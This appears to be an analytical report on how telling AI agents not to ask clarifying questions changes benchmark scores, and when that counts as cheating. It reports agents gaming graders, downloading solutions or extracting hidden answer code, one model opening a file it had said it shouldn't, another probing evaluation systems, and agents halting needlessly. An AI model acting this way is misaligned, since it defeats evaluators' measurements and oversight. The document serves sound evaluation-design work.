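The agent asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Its average partial-credit score was 39.3% without a question tool. Being able to ask raised the score by 25.6 points, to 64.9%, with the waiting user and by 16.7 points, to 56.0%, with the busy one.

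The drop from 266 to 124 questions combines the effects of encouraging and discouraging questions. Compared with the usual prompt, which had no note, the busy note cut the number of questions by a third and the gain by 28%. The waiting note increased questions by 43% but the gain by only 10%. The usual prompt told the agent that information might be missing, which may explain why further encouragement helped little.

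The busy note is also milder than a ban because it allows questions about serious gaps. If the agent had obeyed a complete ban and otherwise worked as it did without the tool, it would have lost all 23.3 points it gained from asking under the usual prompt. The note also combines a description of the user, a rule about when to interrupt and advice to make assumptions, so we can't tell from the experiment which part mattered. The experiment covered only one model, now superseded, and partial credit was the only score reported for each description.

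Pu and colleagues conclude that agents accept a higher risk of failure when asking is burdensome. A busy person may want that, but in a benchmark the busy user is a program, so the agent gives up part of its score without saving anyone's time.

### Telling agents to ask more

Ning and colleagues tried the opposite by adding a clarification phase before the phone tasks. The agent lists the details that depend on the user's preferences or intentions, tries to settle each one from the activity log, and writes a short question for each detail that remains. It may return an empty list, and it can still ask questions during the task.

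| Measure (%) | Claude Sonnet 5, usual prompt | Claude Sonnet 5, added phase | Qwen 3.8-27B, usual prompt | Qwen 3.8-27B, added phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully correct | 39.2 | 53.8 | 26.2 | 35.4 |
| Correct choices, answer known only to the user | 41.5 | 82.0 | 29.4 | 65.0 |
| Correct choices, answer in the log | 74.2 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| Question recall | 25.7 | 85.0 | 21.2 | 69.0 |
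| Question precision | 60.4 | 42.5 | 70.6 | 60.9 |

Nearly all of Claude's improvement came from choices that only the user could settle. The usual prompt already told both agents to ask when necessary, so a separate step for finding gaps evidently helped more than that instruction did.

But many of the extra questions were not useful. The percentages imply that the benchmark has 113 facts that only the user knows. Claude's requests that obtained no new fact of this kind therefore rose from about 19 to about 130, or one per task. Qwen's rose from about 10 to 50. An agent that asks this much would probably irritate its user, even though it gets more tasks right.

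Commercial coding agents respond even more strongly to such changes. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave several of them software tasks with deliberate gaps. With default settings, the agents rarely used their built-in question tools. The researchers attribute this partly to the harnesses, some of which strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent starts implementing its plan. A submitter who never wrote a no-questions instruction can therefore still enter an agent that has one built in.

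The team then added a guide to asking, stronger guidance in the system prompt and its own question tool. The best additions raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, and from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7.

The two agents responded to different wording. Codex improved most when told that it "MUST ask" or it would fail the task, and that it must not infer answers from the existing code. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, by the team's count. Claude Code reached only 12% with the same text. The rule against inferring answers raised Claude Code's success rate by 22% in relative terms, which suggests that its main obstacle was its readiness to infer them.

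Some of the improvement may be due to the new question tool, which the agents used more readily than their own. The benchmark also suits this treatment unusually well because every task has several gaps, so the warning that an agent will fail if it doesn't ask is almost always true. On tasks without gaps, the warning would be false and would lead agents that believed it to look for unnecessary questions.

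### Three effects on a score

Telling agents not to ask questions can stop them from halting needlessly on complete tasks, but it can also make them guess on underspecified tasks where they need to ask. It can also hide differences in judgement between models. The earlier example, with 60 complete tasks and 40 that each lack a fact, shows how these effects combine. Agent A never asks, while agent B asks about all 40 missing facts and also asks needlessly on 15 complete tasks.

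Suppose the prompt forbids questions, both agents obey, and B then guesses as well as A.

| Arrangement | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|
| A question ends the run, questions allowed | 52 | 36 |
| A question ends the run, questions forbidden | 52 | 52 |
| The user answers, questions allowed | 52 | 80 |
| The user answers, questions forbidden | 52 | 52 |

If asking a question ends the run, an instruction not to ask raises B's score by 16 tasks. Twelve of these are fully specified tasks on which B no longer halts, and the other four are lucky guesses. If the user would answer, the instruction lowers B's score by 28 tasks. In both cases, A and B get the same score under the instruction, although B recognised every gap and A asked about none.

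The table doesn't show the harm an agent does by finishing a task wrongly. B leaves all 40 underspecified tasks unfinished when a question ends the run, but finishes 36 of them wrongly under the ban. An outcome grader gives zero in both cases, even though sending a report to the wrong team does more damage than not sending it.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much agents would gain from having their questions answered. When the missing information concerned the goal or context, nearly all the gain came from completing work that was otherwise left unfinished. The share of runs that finished the work but broke a rule changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Telling agents not to ask might also lead them to finish some of the unfinished work, but the estimate doesn't show how much of it they would get right without answers.

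### How much evidence is there for each effect?

The guessing effect has the most direct support, from the busy-user experiment. Fewer questions led to less progress, but Pu and colleagues didn't report how often the agent guessed right when it didn't ask.

The evidence on needless halts comes mainly from the companies. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, during complex unattended work, sometimes stops to ask permission for a step the original request already covered. Anthropic recommends its autonomy text to remedy this but gives no figures for how often the model halts with and without it.

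Earlier results put a rough limit on how much an instruction not to ask can help. In the experiment with full and shortened bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4 asked needless questions on 8% of the full reports when the prompt merely allowed questions. If every such question had ended the run, obeying a ban could have recovered at most 8% of those tasks. A ban also can't help with runs that stop for other reasons. Huang and colleagues caution that an unfinished run isn't necessarily a decision to ask for information.

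Needless halts also matter much less when somebody answers. Pu and colleagues labelled some of their underspecified tasks benign because agents could reliably fill the gap themselves, so these are the closest thing in their data to complete tasks. Five models averaged a 94% success rate on the 20 benign tool-use tasks, both with and without the question tool, and 80% both ways on 15 benign office tasks. Individual models moved in both directions, but with so few tasks, a different outcome on one or two can look like a large change. There is no sign that being able to ask generally derailed the work, so a ban on asking would have done little to improve scores.

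The evidence that a ban on questions would hide differences in judgement is indirect, because it comes from removing the question tool, not from telling models not to ask. On Pu and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first of four models without the tool and GPT-5.2 was joint last. With the tool, GPT-5.2 overtook Claude. If both models obeyed a ban, their ranking would probably be the same as without the tool, which would hide GPT-5.2's ability to get the information it needed.

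The size of that reversal is uncertain. Without the tool, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 tasks labelled as having critical gaps and all of the other 69. Such a clean split suggests that the team used GPT-5.2's own runs to assign the labels. If so, its 69% success rate without the tool reflects how many tasks of each kind the team selected, and fresh runs might give a different figure.

Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding agents. Codex led Claude Code by about 4 percentage points with default settings and by 38 with each agent's best additions, so the defaults hid most of the difference in what the two could do when pushed to ask. But this comparison also depends on how each agent responds to particular wording, as would a comparison under a ban on questions. One model might obey the ban literally while another still asked about serious gaps, so their scores would partly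 measure obedience.

None of these experiments ran complete tasks with and without a no-questions instruction. An evaluator could add the instruction to half the runs of each task, once in a harness where questions go unanswered and once with a simulated user. Running underspecified versions of the same tasks would measure how much the instruction hurts performance when information is missing. The evaluator would need to record halts, questions and wrong completions separately. If an agent halted on 8% of complete tasks, 200 runs without the instruction would contain about 16 halts, enough to detect whether the instruction removed most of them.

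## When does telling a model not to ask count as cheating?

A no-questions instruction is usually legitimate in a test where nobody could answer a question. It becomes cheating when it comes with answers to the tasks, or when a submitter uses it to get round a test of whether the model asks questions. In other cases nobody cheats, but the comparison is unfair or the published score misleads people. The organisations that define cheating in agent tests had other conduct in mind, such as downloading solutions, so applying their definitions to questions takes some interpretation.

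### Whose conduct counts as cheating?

In 2025 guidance from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating by what the model does. Under their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

CAISI's records contain two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer, for example by searching the internet for a walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended work. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular security flaw, some crashed the server with a generic attack instead. At least 4.8% of CAISI's runs on that benchmark succeeded through cheating.

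CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, because the score may then no longer measure the intended skill. It doesn't matter whether the model broke a written rule or should have known better.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating more narrowly. The action must be outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules, and it must also serve as a shortcut or workaround that the task should not permit. Every model the institute tested for this behaviour attempted it at least some of the time.

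The Terminal-Bench team counts it as cheating when submitters to its command-line benchmark alter the benchmark to their agent's advantage or give the agent task-specific information. If the model itself exploits a loophole, the team calls this reward hacking instead and gives that run a score of zero. For cheating, the team removes the whole submission and decides case by case whether the organisation may enter again.

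A person writes the no-questions instruction, so Terminal-Bench's definition of cheating is the most relevant for judging that person. The CAISI and UK AISI definitions matter more for judging how the agent responds to the instruction.

### What has Terminal-Bench penalised?

In September 2025, the agent OB-1 seemed to have taken first place on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), OB-1's developer, OpenBlock Labs, had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed five minutes. This lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on 3 and left 2 unchanged.

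The Terminal-Bench team compared this to giving one student extra time in an exam. It believed that OpenBlock had acted in good faith, and replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. With the correct limits, OB-1 came first again. The team's later notice on cheating still lists the episode as an example, so a submitter can apparently cheat by this standard without intending to.

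The other incidents in the notice involve solutions or tests. OpenBlock also stored encrypted solutions in OB-1's program file, and later apologised. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the folder of tests for each task, which the company described as an accident. The team removed both agents from the leaderboard. ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team lists this as cheating too, but only set those runs' scores to zero, the penalty for reward hacking.

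None of this concerns clarifying questions, and the current entry checks don't either. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires entrants to Terminal-Bench 2.1 to run each task at least five times and leave the time limits and computing resources unchanged. A language model then reviews the records of the runs. The entry form has fields for the names of the agent, its developer and its models, but not for the agent's prompt.

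Reviewers have no category for a no-questions instruction either. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* is a set of 1,000 recorded Terminal-Bench runs for testing automatic reviewers. Its three labels cover cheating through the harness, reward hacking within a task, and refusals. The CAISI and UK AISI definitions don't mention clarifying questions either. A submitter who adds a no-questions instruction therefore breaks no specific rule in any of these documents, and reviewers can judge whether it is acceptable only by the documents' general principles.

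### The case for allowing the instruction

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gave a good reason for telling a model not to ask questions in its March 2024 guidelines. It wanted evaluators to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further training, prompting and tool-building. A model that fails only because of an easily changed habit may still have a dangerous ability, and a low score would hide it.

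The guidelines divide failures into three groups. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. "Spurious" failures are easy to fix and don't reflect the model's underlying ability. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks but may cause problems on others.

METR's examples of spurious failures include trying to ask a human for clarification when this isn't possible, and waiting for confirmation or more information. Evaluators should deal with such failures before reporting a score. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch over it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. METR also notes that the best disposition for a product may differ from the best one for a test. An agent that normally checks with its user is an example.

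METR's guidelines also support adding a line to the prompt. They class a failure as spurious if the model lacked generally useful knowledge, such as how its tools work, and adding the same text to every prompt would fix it. The fact that nobody will answer questions is knowledge of this kind. If the model fails because it lacks a hint about one particular task, METR counts the failure as real. This distinction closely matches Terminal-Bench's ban on task-specific information.

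METR also holds the task's designer partly responsible. If an agent interprets an ambiguous instruction reasonably but gets a low score, METR calls this a bug in the task. An evaluator who tells agents not to ask must therefore also accept reasonable interpretations. Suppose the evaluator tells an agent to proceed without asking which team should get a report, then gives credit only for sending it to finance. If the agent reasonably picks another team, its failure is spurious under METR's guidelines.

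One sign of such a task is that results vary greatly between runs. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The instructions may have several plausible interpretations, although a crash or a lucky guess could produce the same pattern.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have also treated unclear tasks as faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* reports an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the three kinds of defect were mismatches between the instructions and the tests, changes in outside software, and limits too tight for valid solutions. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, but the ranking hardly changed. Telling agents not to ask would have left the mismatches in place.

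### How far does METR's argument go?

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using this method or tested whether the types of failure behaved as it expected.

Under the criteria in METR's guidelines, a fix for a spurious failure should work on nearly every set of tasks. An instruction not to ask questions fails this test because it does harm when a user could have answered. If a benchmark includes tasks with and without a user, asking is a tradeoff. The guidelines therefore support the instruction for tests of solo work, but not for every agent test.

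A METR researcher wrote in January that METR's tasks are self-contained and that none involves a multi-turn interaction with a human (METR, 2026). The researcher therefore saw no way to tell from these tasks whether an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or only someone who works completely alone.

METR apparently continued to separate spurious failures from real ones after 2024. Sparkco's *Implications of GPT-5 Benchmark Saturation*, a company's second-hand account, reports that METR judged about 25–35% of GPT-5's failures to be spurious, for reasons such as ambiguous specifications and missing tools or permissions. Excluding five faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 41 minutes.

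METR's more recent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dealt mainly with false successes. In its June report, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It normally marks cheating attempts as failures. Neither the January article nor the June report mentions whether METR tells agents that nobody will answer their questions, so it is unclear how closely METR still follows this part of its guidelines.

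### Six cases

A no-questions instruction can lead to cheating, an unfair comparison or misleading reporting. Cheating means getting a better score by breaking or evading the conditions of the test. A comparison is unfair if the competitors worked under different conditions, even if nobody broke a rule. Reporting is misleading if it leads people to think an accurate published score measures something else.

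An evaluator can judge whether telling a model not to ask is cheating by checking whether the instruction is true, whether it is general or contains information about particular tasks, and whether the test still measures the intended skill. The evaluator also needs to know whether all competitors work under the same conditions and whether the published result discloses the instruction.

The table applies the first four checks. It assumes that the test measures work without a user, except in the case where the test scores asking.

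| Case | True? | General? | Same skill measured? | Same conditions for all? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator tells every agent that nobody will answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| A submitter adds the same line to its own harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Others may add it too | Legitimate if submitters may write their own prompts |
| Only one of the compared models gets the line | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unfair comparison |
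| Someone adds the line to a test that scores asking | Not if a simulated user answers | Yes | No | Depends on who adds it | Invalid result, and cheating if a submitter does it to gain an advantage |
| A submitter adds the line with answers to the ambiguities | Yes | No | No | No | Cheating |
| The tested agent may not ask, but the product does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Others may do the same | Legitimate entry, misleading if the seller hides the difference |

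Disclosure can prevent misleading reporting and help people recognise an unfair comparison, but it doesn't make it acceptable to give an agent the answers. A score obtained that way would be worthless even if the submitter were open about it.

### Telling agents the truth about the test

An evaluator who truthfully tells every agent that nobody will answer questions is describing a condition they all share. Terminal-Bench 3.0 already does something similar, giving all agents a prompt with their time limit and an instruction not to look online for task-specific solutions or hints. The team reports that this instruction is surprisingly effective.

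The wording should not forbid more than necessary. CAISI advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules" they intend to enforce, and gives one of its own mistakes as an example. Its prompt for CVE-Bench had told agents to use only the material provided, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the target program's source code. The new rule permits this but still forbids looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it.

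The instruction "Nobody will answer questions during this task" is better than "Never ask a question" because it still lets an agent finish with a question when a guess could do serious damage.

Adding the truthful no-questions line doesn't alter the benchmark, at least on a leaderboard where submitters bring their own harnesses, because the prompt is part of the agent they enter. OB-1's longer time limits were different because Terminal-Bench sets the limits for everyone. A no-questions instruction changes how an agent uses its time but doesn't give it more time.

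The line telling a model not to ask does tailor the agent to the test, which someone could object to, but so does other permitted work on a harness. Such work can affect scores considerably. In the audit of Terminal-Bench, changing the harness while keeping the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap closed when the agents had a larger budget for each task, which suggests that the weaker harness mainly needed more time.

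It would still be better for the evaluator to give every agent the instruction not to ask questions. Otherwise, an agent's rank depends partly on whether its developer discovered that the agent was waiting for replies. Developers with more money for trial runs are more likely to discover this.

### When only one model gets the line

The same instruction skews a comparison between models when an evaluator gives it to only one of them. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, if asking a question ends the run, agent B's scores with and without the ban on questions would differ by 16 percentage points, even though the model is identical.

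This could easily happen by accident. A company might test its own model in a harness with the line built in and a rival's model in a harness without it. None of the three definitions clearly covers this, because the model has exploited nothing and the company may not have altered the tasks or supplied any answers.

CAISI discovered a similar mismatch when it read other evaluators' published records. It had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, with internet access, while the others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which setting to use. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers document what agents should have access to and which rules belong in the prompt. For questions, this would mean specifying whether anyone answers them and exactly what the agent is told about that.

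Giving every model the same text is the simplest way to make conditions equal, but METR's approach suggests another. An evaluator who wants to find each model's full ability could tune the prompt for each one. The models might then get different instructions about asking questions, but the comparison could still be fair if the evaluator put the same effort into tuning each prompt. It would be unfair to tune the prompt for a favoured model and run the others with their defaults.

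### When the line contains answers

Suppose a submitter adds to the prompt, "Nobody will answer questions. When a report is for 'the team', send it to finance." The first sentence describes the test, but the second gives away the answer to a task. Including the second sentence is cheating under Terminal-Bench's definition because it supplies task-specific information.

Including the answer in the prompt would be just as wrong without the instruction not to ask questions. The instruction only helps disguise the answer, since both could appear in a long prompt as advice on working independently. A reviewer who sees only that the agent never asked might mistake its correct choice for good judgement.

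An evaluator can fairly add a missing fact to every agent's instructions, because this only makes the task fully specified. A submitter who adds it only to their own agent's instructions is cheating, because that agent then has a fact that the evaluator withheld from the others.

General advice can come close to giving the agent the answer. "If the instructions don't say where to save a file, use the current folder" would be sensible for many tasks. But if the submitter chose that folder after learning where a benchmark's hidden tests look for the file, the rule gives the agent information about those tests.

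Under METR's guidelines, evaluators adjust an agent on one set of tasks and measure it on another. If the agent does much better on the first set, it may be overfitted, meaning the adjustments work only for those tasks. A submitter could use the same method to check whether a line about default choices is cheating. The line should help on new solo tasks if it truthfully tells the model that no user is available, but it probably won't if it is a disguised answer.

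### When the test scores asking

If a benchmark is meant to show whether an agent recognises when to ask, a no-questions instruction removes part of what it measures.

*CheatBench*, which tests whether agents cheat when they have the opportunity, has a comparable weakness because it often leaves the expectation of honest work implicit. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that stating a prohibition "turns the task into instruction following" and suggests to the agent that someone may be checking. When they added "Don't cheat!" or reminded agents to submit their own work, agents sometimes cheated much less, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the reminder.

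A submitter could add "Don't cheat!" to its harness before entering this benchmark. The line would be general and contain no answers, but the score would no longer show how the agent behaves without a reminder. Similarly, if a benchmark tests whether an agent asks clarifying questions, an instruction not to ask keeps the score from showing what the agent would do on its own. Requiring the agent to ask can have the same effect if every task is missing information.

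Submitters often have little reason to ban questions in such a test because their agents would miss facts they need. But a ban would be tempting if a leaderboard ranked agents by false alarms alone. Agent B asked needlessly on 25% of complete tasks, and a ban would reduce that false-alarm rate to zero, making B's judgement appear perfect.

If the evaluator adds the ban, nobody has cheated, but the result mostly measures obedience. If a submitter adds it to get a better score, calling this cheating is reasonable, though none of the three definitions fits exactly. CAISI's definition describes the damage to validity, but the cheater in it is the model. Terminal-Bench's definition covers submitters, but a general instruction in a harness doesn't clearly alter the benchmark, and it doesn't supply task-specific information.

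A benchmark that scores clarifying questions needs a specific rule against adding instructions about when to ask. The rule should make an exception if the benchmark compares finished products and customers get the same instruction, because the instruction is then part of the product and the product's low rate of asking is a true result.

### When the product asks but the tested agent doesn't

ForgeCode's coding agent normally asks about ambiguous requirements and confirms major design decisions. The company's *Benchmarks Don't Matter* describes this behavior as "catastrophic" on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the agent waited for replies but no user was there to give them. It passed about 25% of the tasks.

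ForgeCode then created a "Non-Interactive Mode" for evaluation, with a new prompt that prohibited the agent from asking for clarification and required it to assume reasonable defaults and commit to an answer. The pass rate rose to about 38%, but ForgeCode had also renamed tools and built small tests to find errors in how the agent used them, so the instruction may account for only part of the 13-point gain. Most of the later rise to 78.4% came after the company required the agent to use a task list and made it faster.

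Judged only on the evidence about questions, the mode that told the model not to ask was legitimate. Nobody could answer questions during the runs, the instruction was general, and other submitters could have used one like it. METR's guidelines also recommend such an instruction when a product's default behavior makes it fail a test of working alone. Separately, ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions in some runs, which would have been unacceptable in any mode.

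Whether the score is misleading depends on how the company presents it. ForgeCode described the mode openly in its March 2026 article, but a banner on the same page gives only a first-place ranking and a later score of 81.8%. A customer who reads only the banner could reasonably assume the product performs this well with its normal settings.

The score doesn't necessarily exaggerate the product's usefulness. With a user present, the normal version, which asks questions, might do better than the tested one, or it might interrupt too often. The benchmark result can't show which, so the seller should state that the tested agent was not allowed to ask and, ideally, also test the normal version with someone who replies.

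### What if the agent asks anyway?

An agent that asks "Which team?" after the prompt forbids questions has broken an instruction. It hasn't necessarily cheated, because UK AISI's definition also requires a shortcut, and a question that nobody answers doesn't give the agent one.

The case is less clear if a simulated user replies "finance". Suppose the evaluator wanted to test how agents manage alone and left the question tool connected by mistake. The agent would then have learned the fact in a way the task was not meant to allow, so UK AISI's definition would probably apply. METR's would too, since the agent improved its result with a forbidden strategy. The question could count as cheating by CAISI's standard even without a written ban, if the answer meant the test no longer measured solo work.

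What the agent asks for also matters. In one *CheatBench* task, the agent has to factor a large number in a timed interview that forbids code. Phan and colleagues count writing code as cheating here, though it would normally be sensible, because the interviewer wants to see the agent do the calculation itself. Asking "How do I fix this bug?" in a coding test could be a similar shortcut, but asking "May I delete these records?" is not, because it requests permission and leaves all the technical work to the agent.

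Evaluators should record questions a model asks after being told not to separately from cheating. When cheating attempts count as failures, this classification can greatly change a model's result. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a range of uncertainty from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The attempts included extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer, which is far more serious than asking a user for a missing detail.

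A ban on questions might also encourage worse conduct. If a task omits a fact the agent needs and nobody will supply it, the agent may have no honest way to be sure of passing. It could look for the fact in the grader's files, which would be cheating under every definition that applies to models.

Agents appear to cheat when honest work fails. Phan and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected. It wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted work, then opened the file in its next step. In a UK AISI hacking test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

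Neither example involved a missing fact that a user could have supplied, so the examples don't show that banning questions causes cheating. An evaluator could test this by giving agents the same underspecified tasks with and without a way to ask questions, leaving a tempting file in both environments, and comparing how often the agents open it.

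## Which scoring rule fits which kind of test?

The right rule for scoring questions depends on how people will use the score. A company choosing an agent for overnight jobs needs to know how well it performs when nobody can reply, while one whose staff will work alongside the agent needs to know whether it asks the right questions.

Official guidance on AI testing also starts from the use. NAAIMES is a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop methods for testing AI. In NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network recommends that evaluators first decide why they are testing, because the purpose affects the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting. A draft American guide has the same order, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES formally leaves agent tests out of scope, though it expects many of its practices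 to carry over, and it offers no rule for clarifying questions. The procedure below is therefore a proposal:

1. Write down the decision that the score will inform.
2. Establish whether anyone would answer the agent's questions in that situation, and how soon.
3. Decide whether noticing missing information is part of the skill. If it isn't, make every task complete. If it is, use complete and underspecified tasks together.
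4. Reproduce those conditions in the test and describe them truthfully to the agent.
5. Fix what a question does to the score before the first run.
6. Publish the conditions with the result.

The third step follows from Zhu and colleagues' principle that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill the benchmark targets. A programming test breaks this principle if it hides a requirement, and a test of judgement breaks it if it spells out every detail.

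For four common uses, the procedure leads to these rules:

| Use of the score | Question channel | What the evaluator tells the agent | Effect of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended work | None | Nobody will reply, and how to state assumptions or stop | No deduction, but unfinished work earns nothing |
| Work with a person available | Yes, with scripted answers | A user is available, and how to reach them | Credit depends on necessary questions, and the evaluator only counts the rest |
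| Upper limit of a dangerous capability | Only if the threat includes a person who could answer | Any true, general wording that improves performance | None, and the run continues |
| Comparison of finished products | Whatever each product offers | Only what a customer would tell it | None on the success rate, but the evaluator publishes the count |

### Unattended work

An agent that works overnight has only its instructions and files. If it stops to ask a question, the customer will find the work unfinished in the morning. A lower score for the unfinished work is therefore fair, as long as the prompt told the agent that nobody would reply. Deducting more points for the question itself would penalize the same loss twice.

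A scoring rule should mark unfinished work differently from wrong work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

An evaluator can separate these outcomes by giving 1 point for a correct result, 0 for stopping and −*h* for a wrong result that does harm *h*. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, carrying on is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*h* on average. It should carry on only when:

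*p* > *h* / (1 + *h*)

If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should continue if it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong result does four times as much harm, the agent needs to be 80% sure, and at twenty times as much, about 95%. The prompt should give the agent some idea of the harm, because otherwise it can't know which threshold applies.

The prompt also has to explain how to stop without answering. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld correct answers they had found because they weren't sure the evidence was sufficient. The benchmark also told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the harness told them to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some agents put an explanation in the answer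 field, which lowered their scores. An evaluator should give agents one clear way to stop, and should check that the harness doesn't contradict it.

### Work with a person available

When staff are at their desks to answer, an agent's questions are a normal part of the work. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*.

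A test of this kind of work needs a way for the agent to ask questions and a mix of complete and underspecified tasks. The rule Chen and colleagues use suits the underspecified tasks because an agent must ask the necessary questions to pass and isn't penalized for extra ones, which the evaluator only counts.

Giving agents credit for every question they ask would be a mistake. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

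The task should also make clear whether the user wants to be consulted. On *PersonaCUABench* tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to act. A single target rate for questions would not suit both kinds of user.

### The upper limit of a dangerous capability

Some tests are meant to show the most a model could do for a determined user, for example in breaking into computer systems. METR's 2024 guidelines, which treat a pointless halt as a fixable failure, suit these tests. The tasks should be fully specified, and if the model asks a question anyway, the harness should send a neutral reply and continue the run. If the model asks whether it has permission to test a server, and it does, the reply should say so.

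Whether a test should let the model ask questions depends on the threat being tested. A criminal using the model could tell it which system to attack, so a misuse test can include a simulated user who answers such questions. The simulated user shouldn't give technical help, because the score would then partly reflect that user's skill. If the worry is a model acting alone, the test shouldn't let it ask questions.

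NAAIMES accepts different prompts for different models in such tests, as long as all models are scored the same way. Like METR, it wants evaluators to tune prompts on tasks kept separate from the final measurement. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement.

The result is an upper limit and doesn't predict what a product will do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The model's tendency to do so could fall by more than 100-fold when it ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research setup. A reassuring result from the product is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do if someone else ran it with a different setup.

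### A comparison of finished products

A buyer comparing products wants to know how each one behaves as sold. The evaluator should therefore keep the default settings, including any instruction in the harness not to ask questions, and add only what a customer would say. Every product that can ask questions should get the same simulated user. The evaluator should publish the success rate and the number of questions side by side, because buyers value their time differently.

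Such a test ranks products, and the ranking may not hold for the models inside them. When Huang and colleagues switched from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate on underspecified tasks rose by 8.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 8.1.

A harness can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common product setup in which the harness makes every critical decision and the model only fills in templates. Models that differ when they make the decisions themselves can get the same score in this setup. For instance, if a product filled every gap with a fixed default, a careful model and a careless one might score the same.

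### The best case for each policy

One argument for penalising questions is that users' attention is scarce. In Anthropic's study, new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. These users evidently didn't want to supervise everything. An agent that can't continue without a reply is also not much use for overnight work.

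But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic thinks they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They were saving their attention for when it mattered, and a question about a missing fact may be one of those times. A fixed deduction would also discourage agents from asking questions, which they already do too rarely. Publishing the number of questions instead lets busy users judge for themselves.

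The argument for allowing questions without scoring them is that users care about outcomes. A traveller wants the right flight and may not mind how the agent chose it. Outcomes are also easier to check than the quality of a question, and an agent can't improve its score by asking questions it doesn't need.

An agent's success on one run can still be a poor predictor of its success on the next. Huang and colleagues found that on underspecified tasks, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in three runs 36.1% of the time, compared with 28.1% in NullClaw. But they succeeded in all three runs only 9.7% of the time, compared with 12.1% in NullClaw. A user who depended on the agent every day might prefer NullClaw despite its lower average. Scoring outcomes alone works well when a guess has almost no chance of passing. Otherwise, an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as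 one that knew the answer.

The main argument for rewarding questions is that an agent that correctly guesses "finance" for one user will also send the report to finance when another user means sales. Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar problem on AssistantBench, where some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search.

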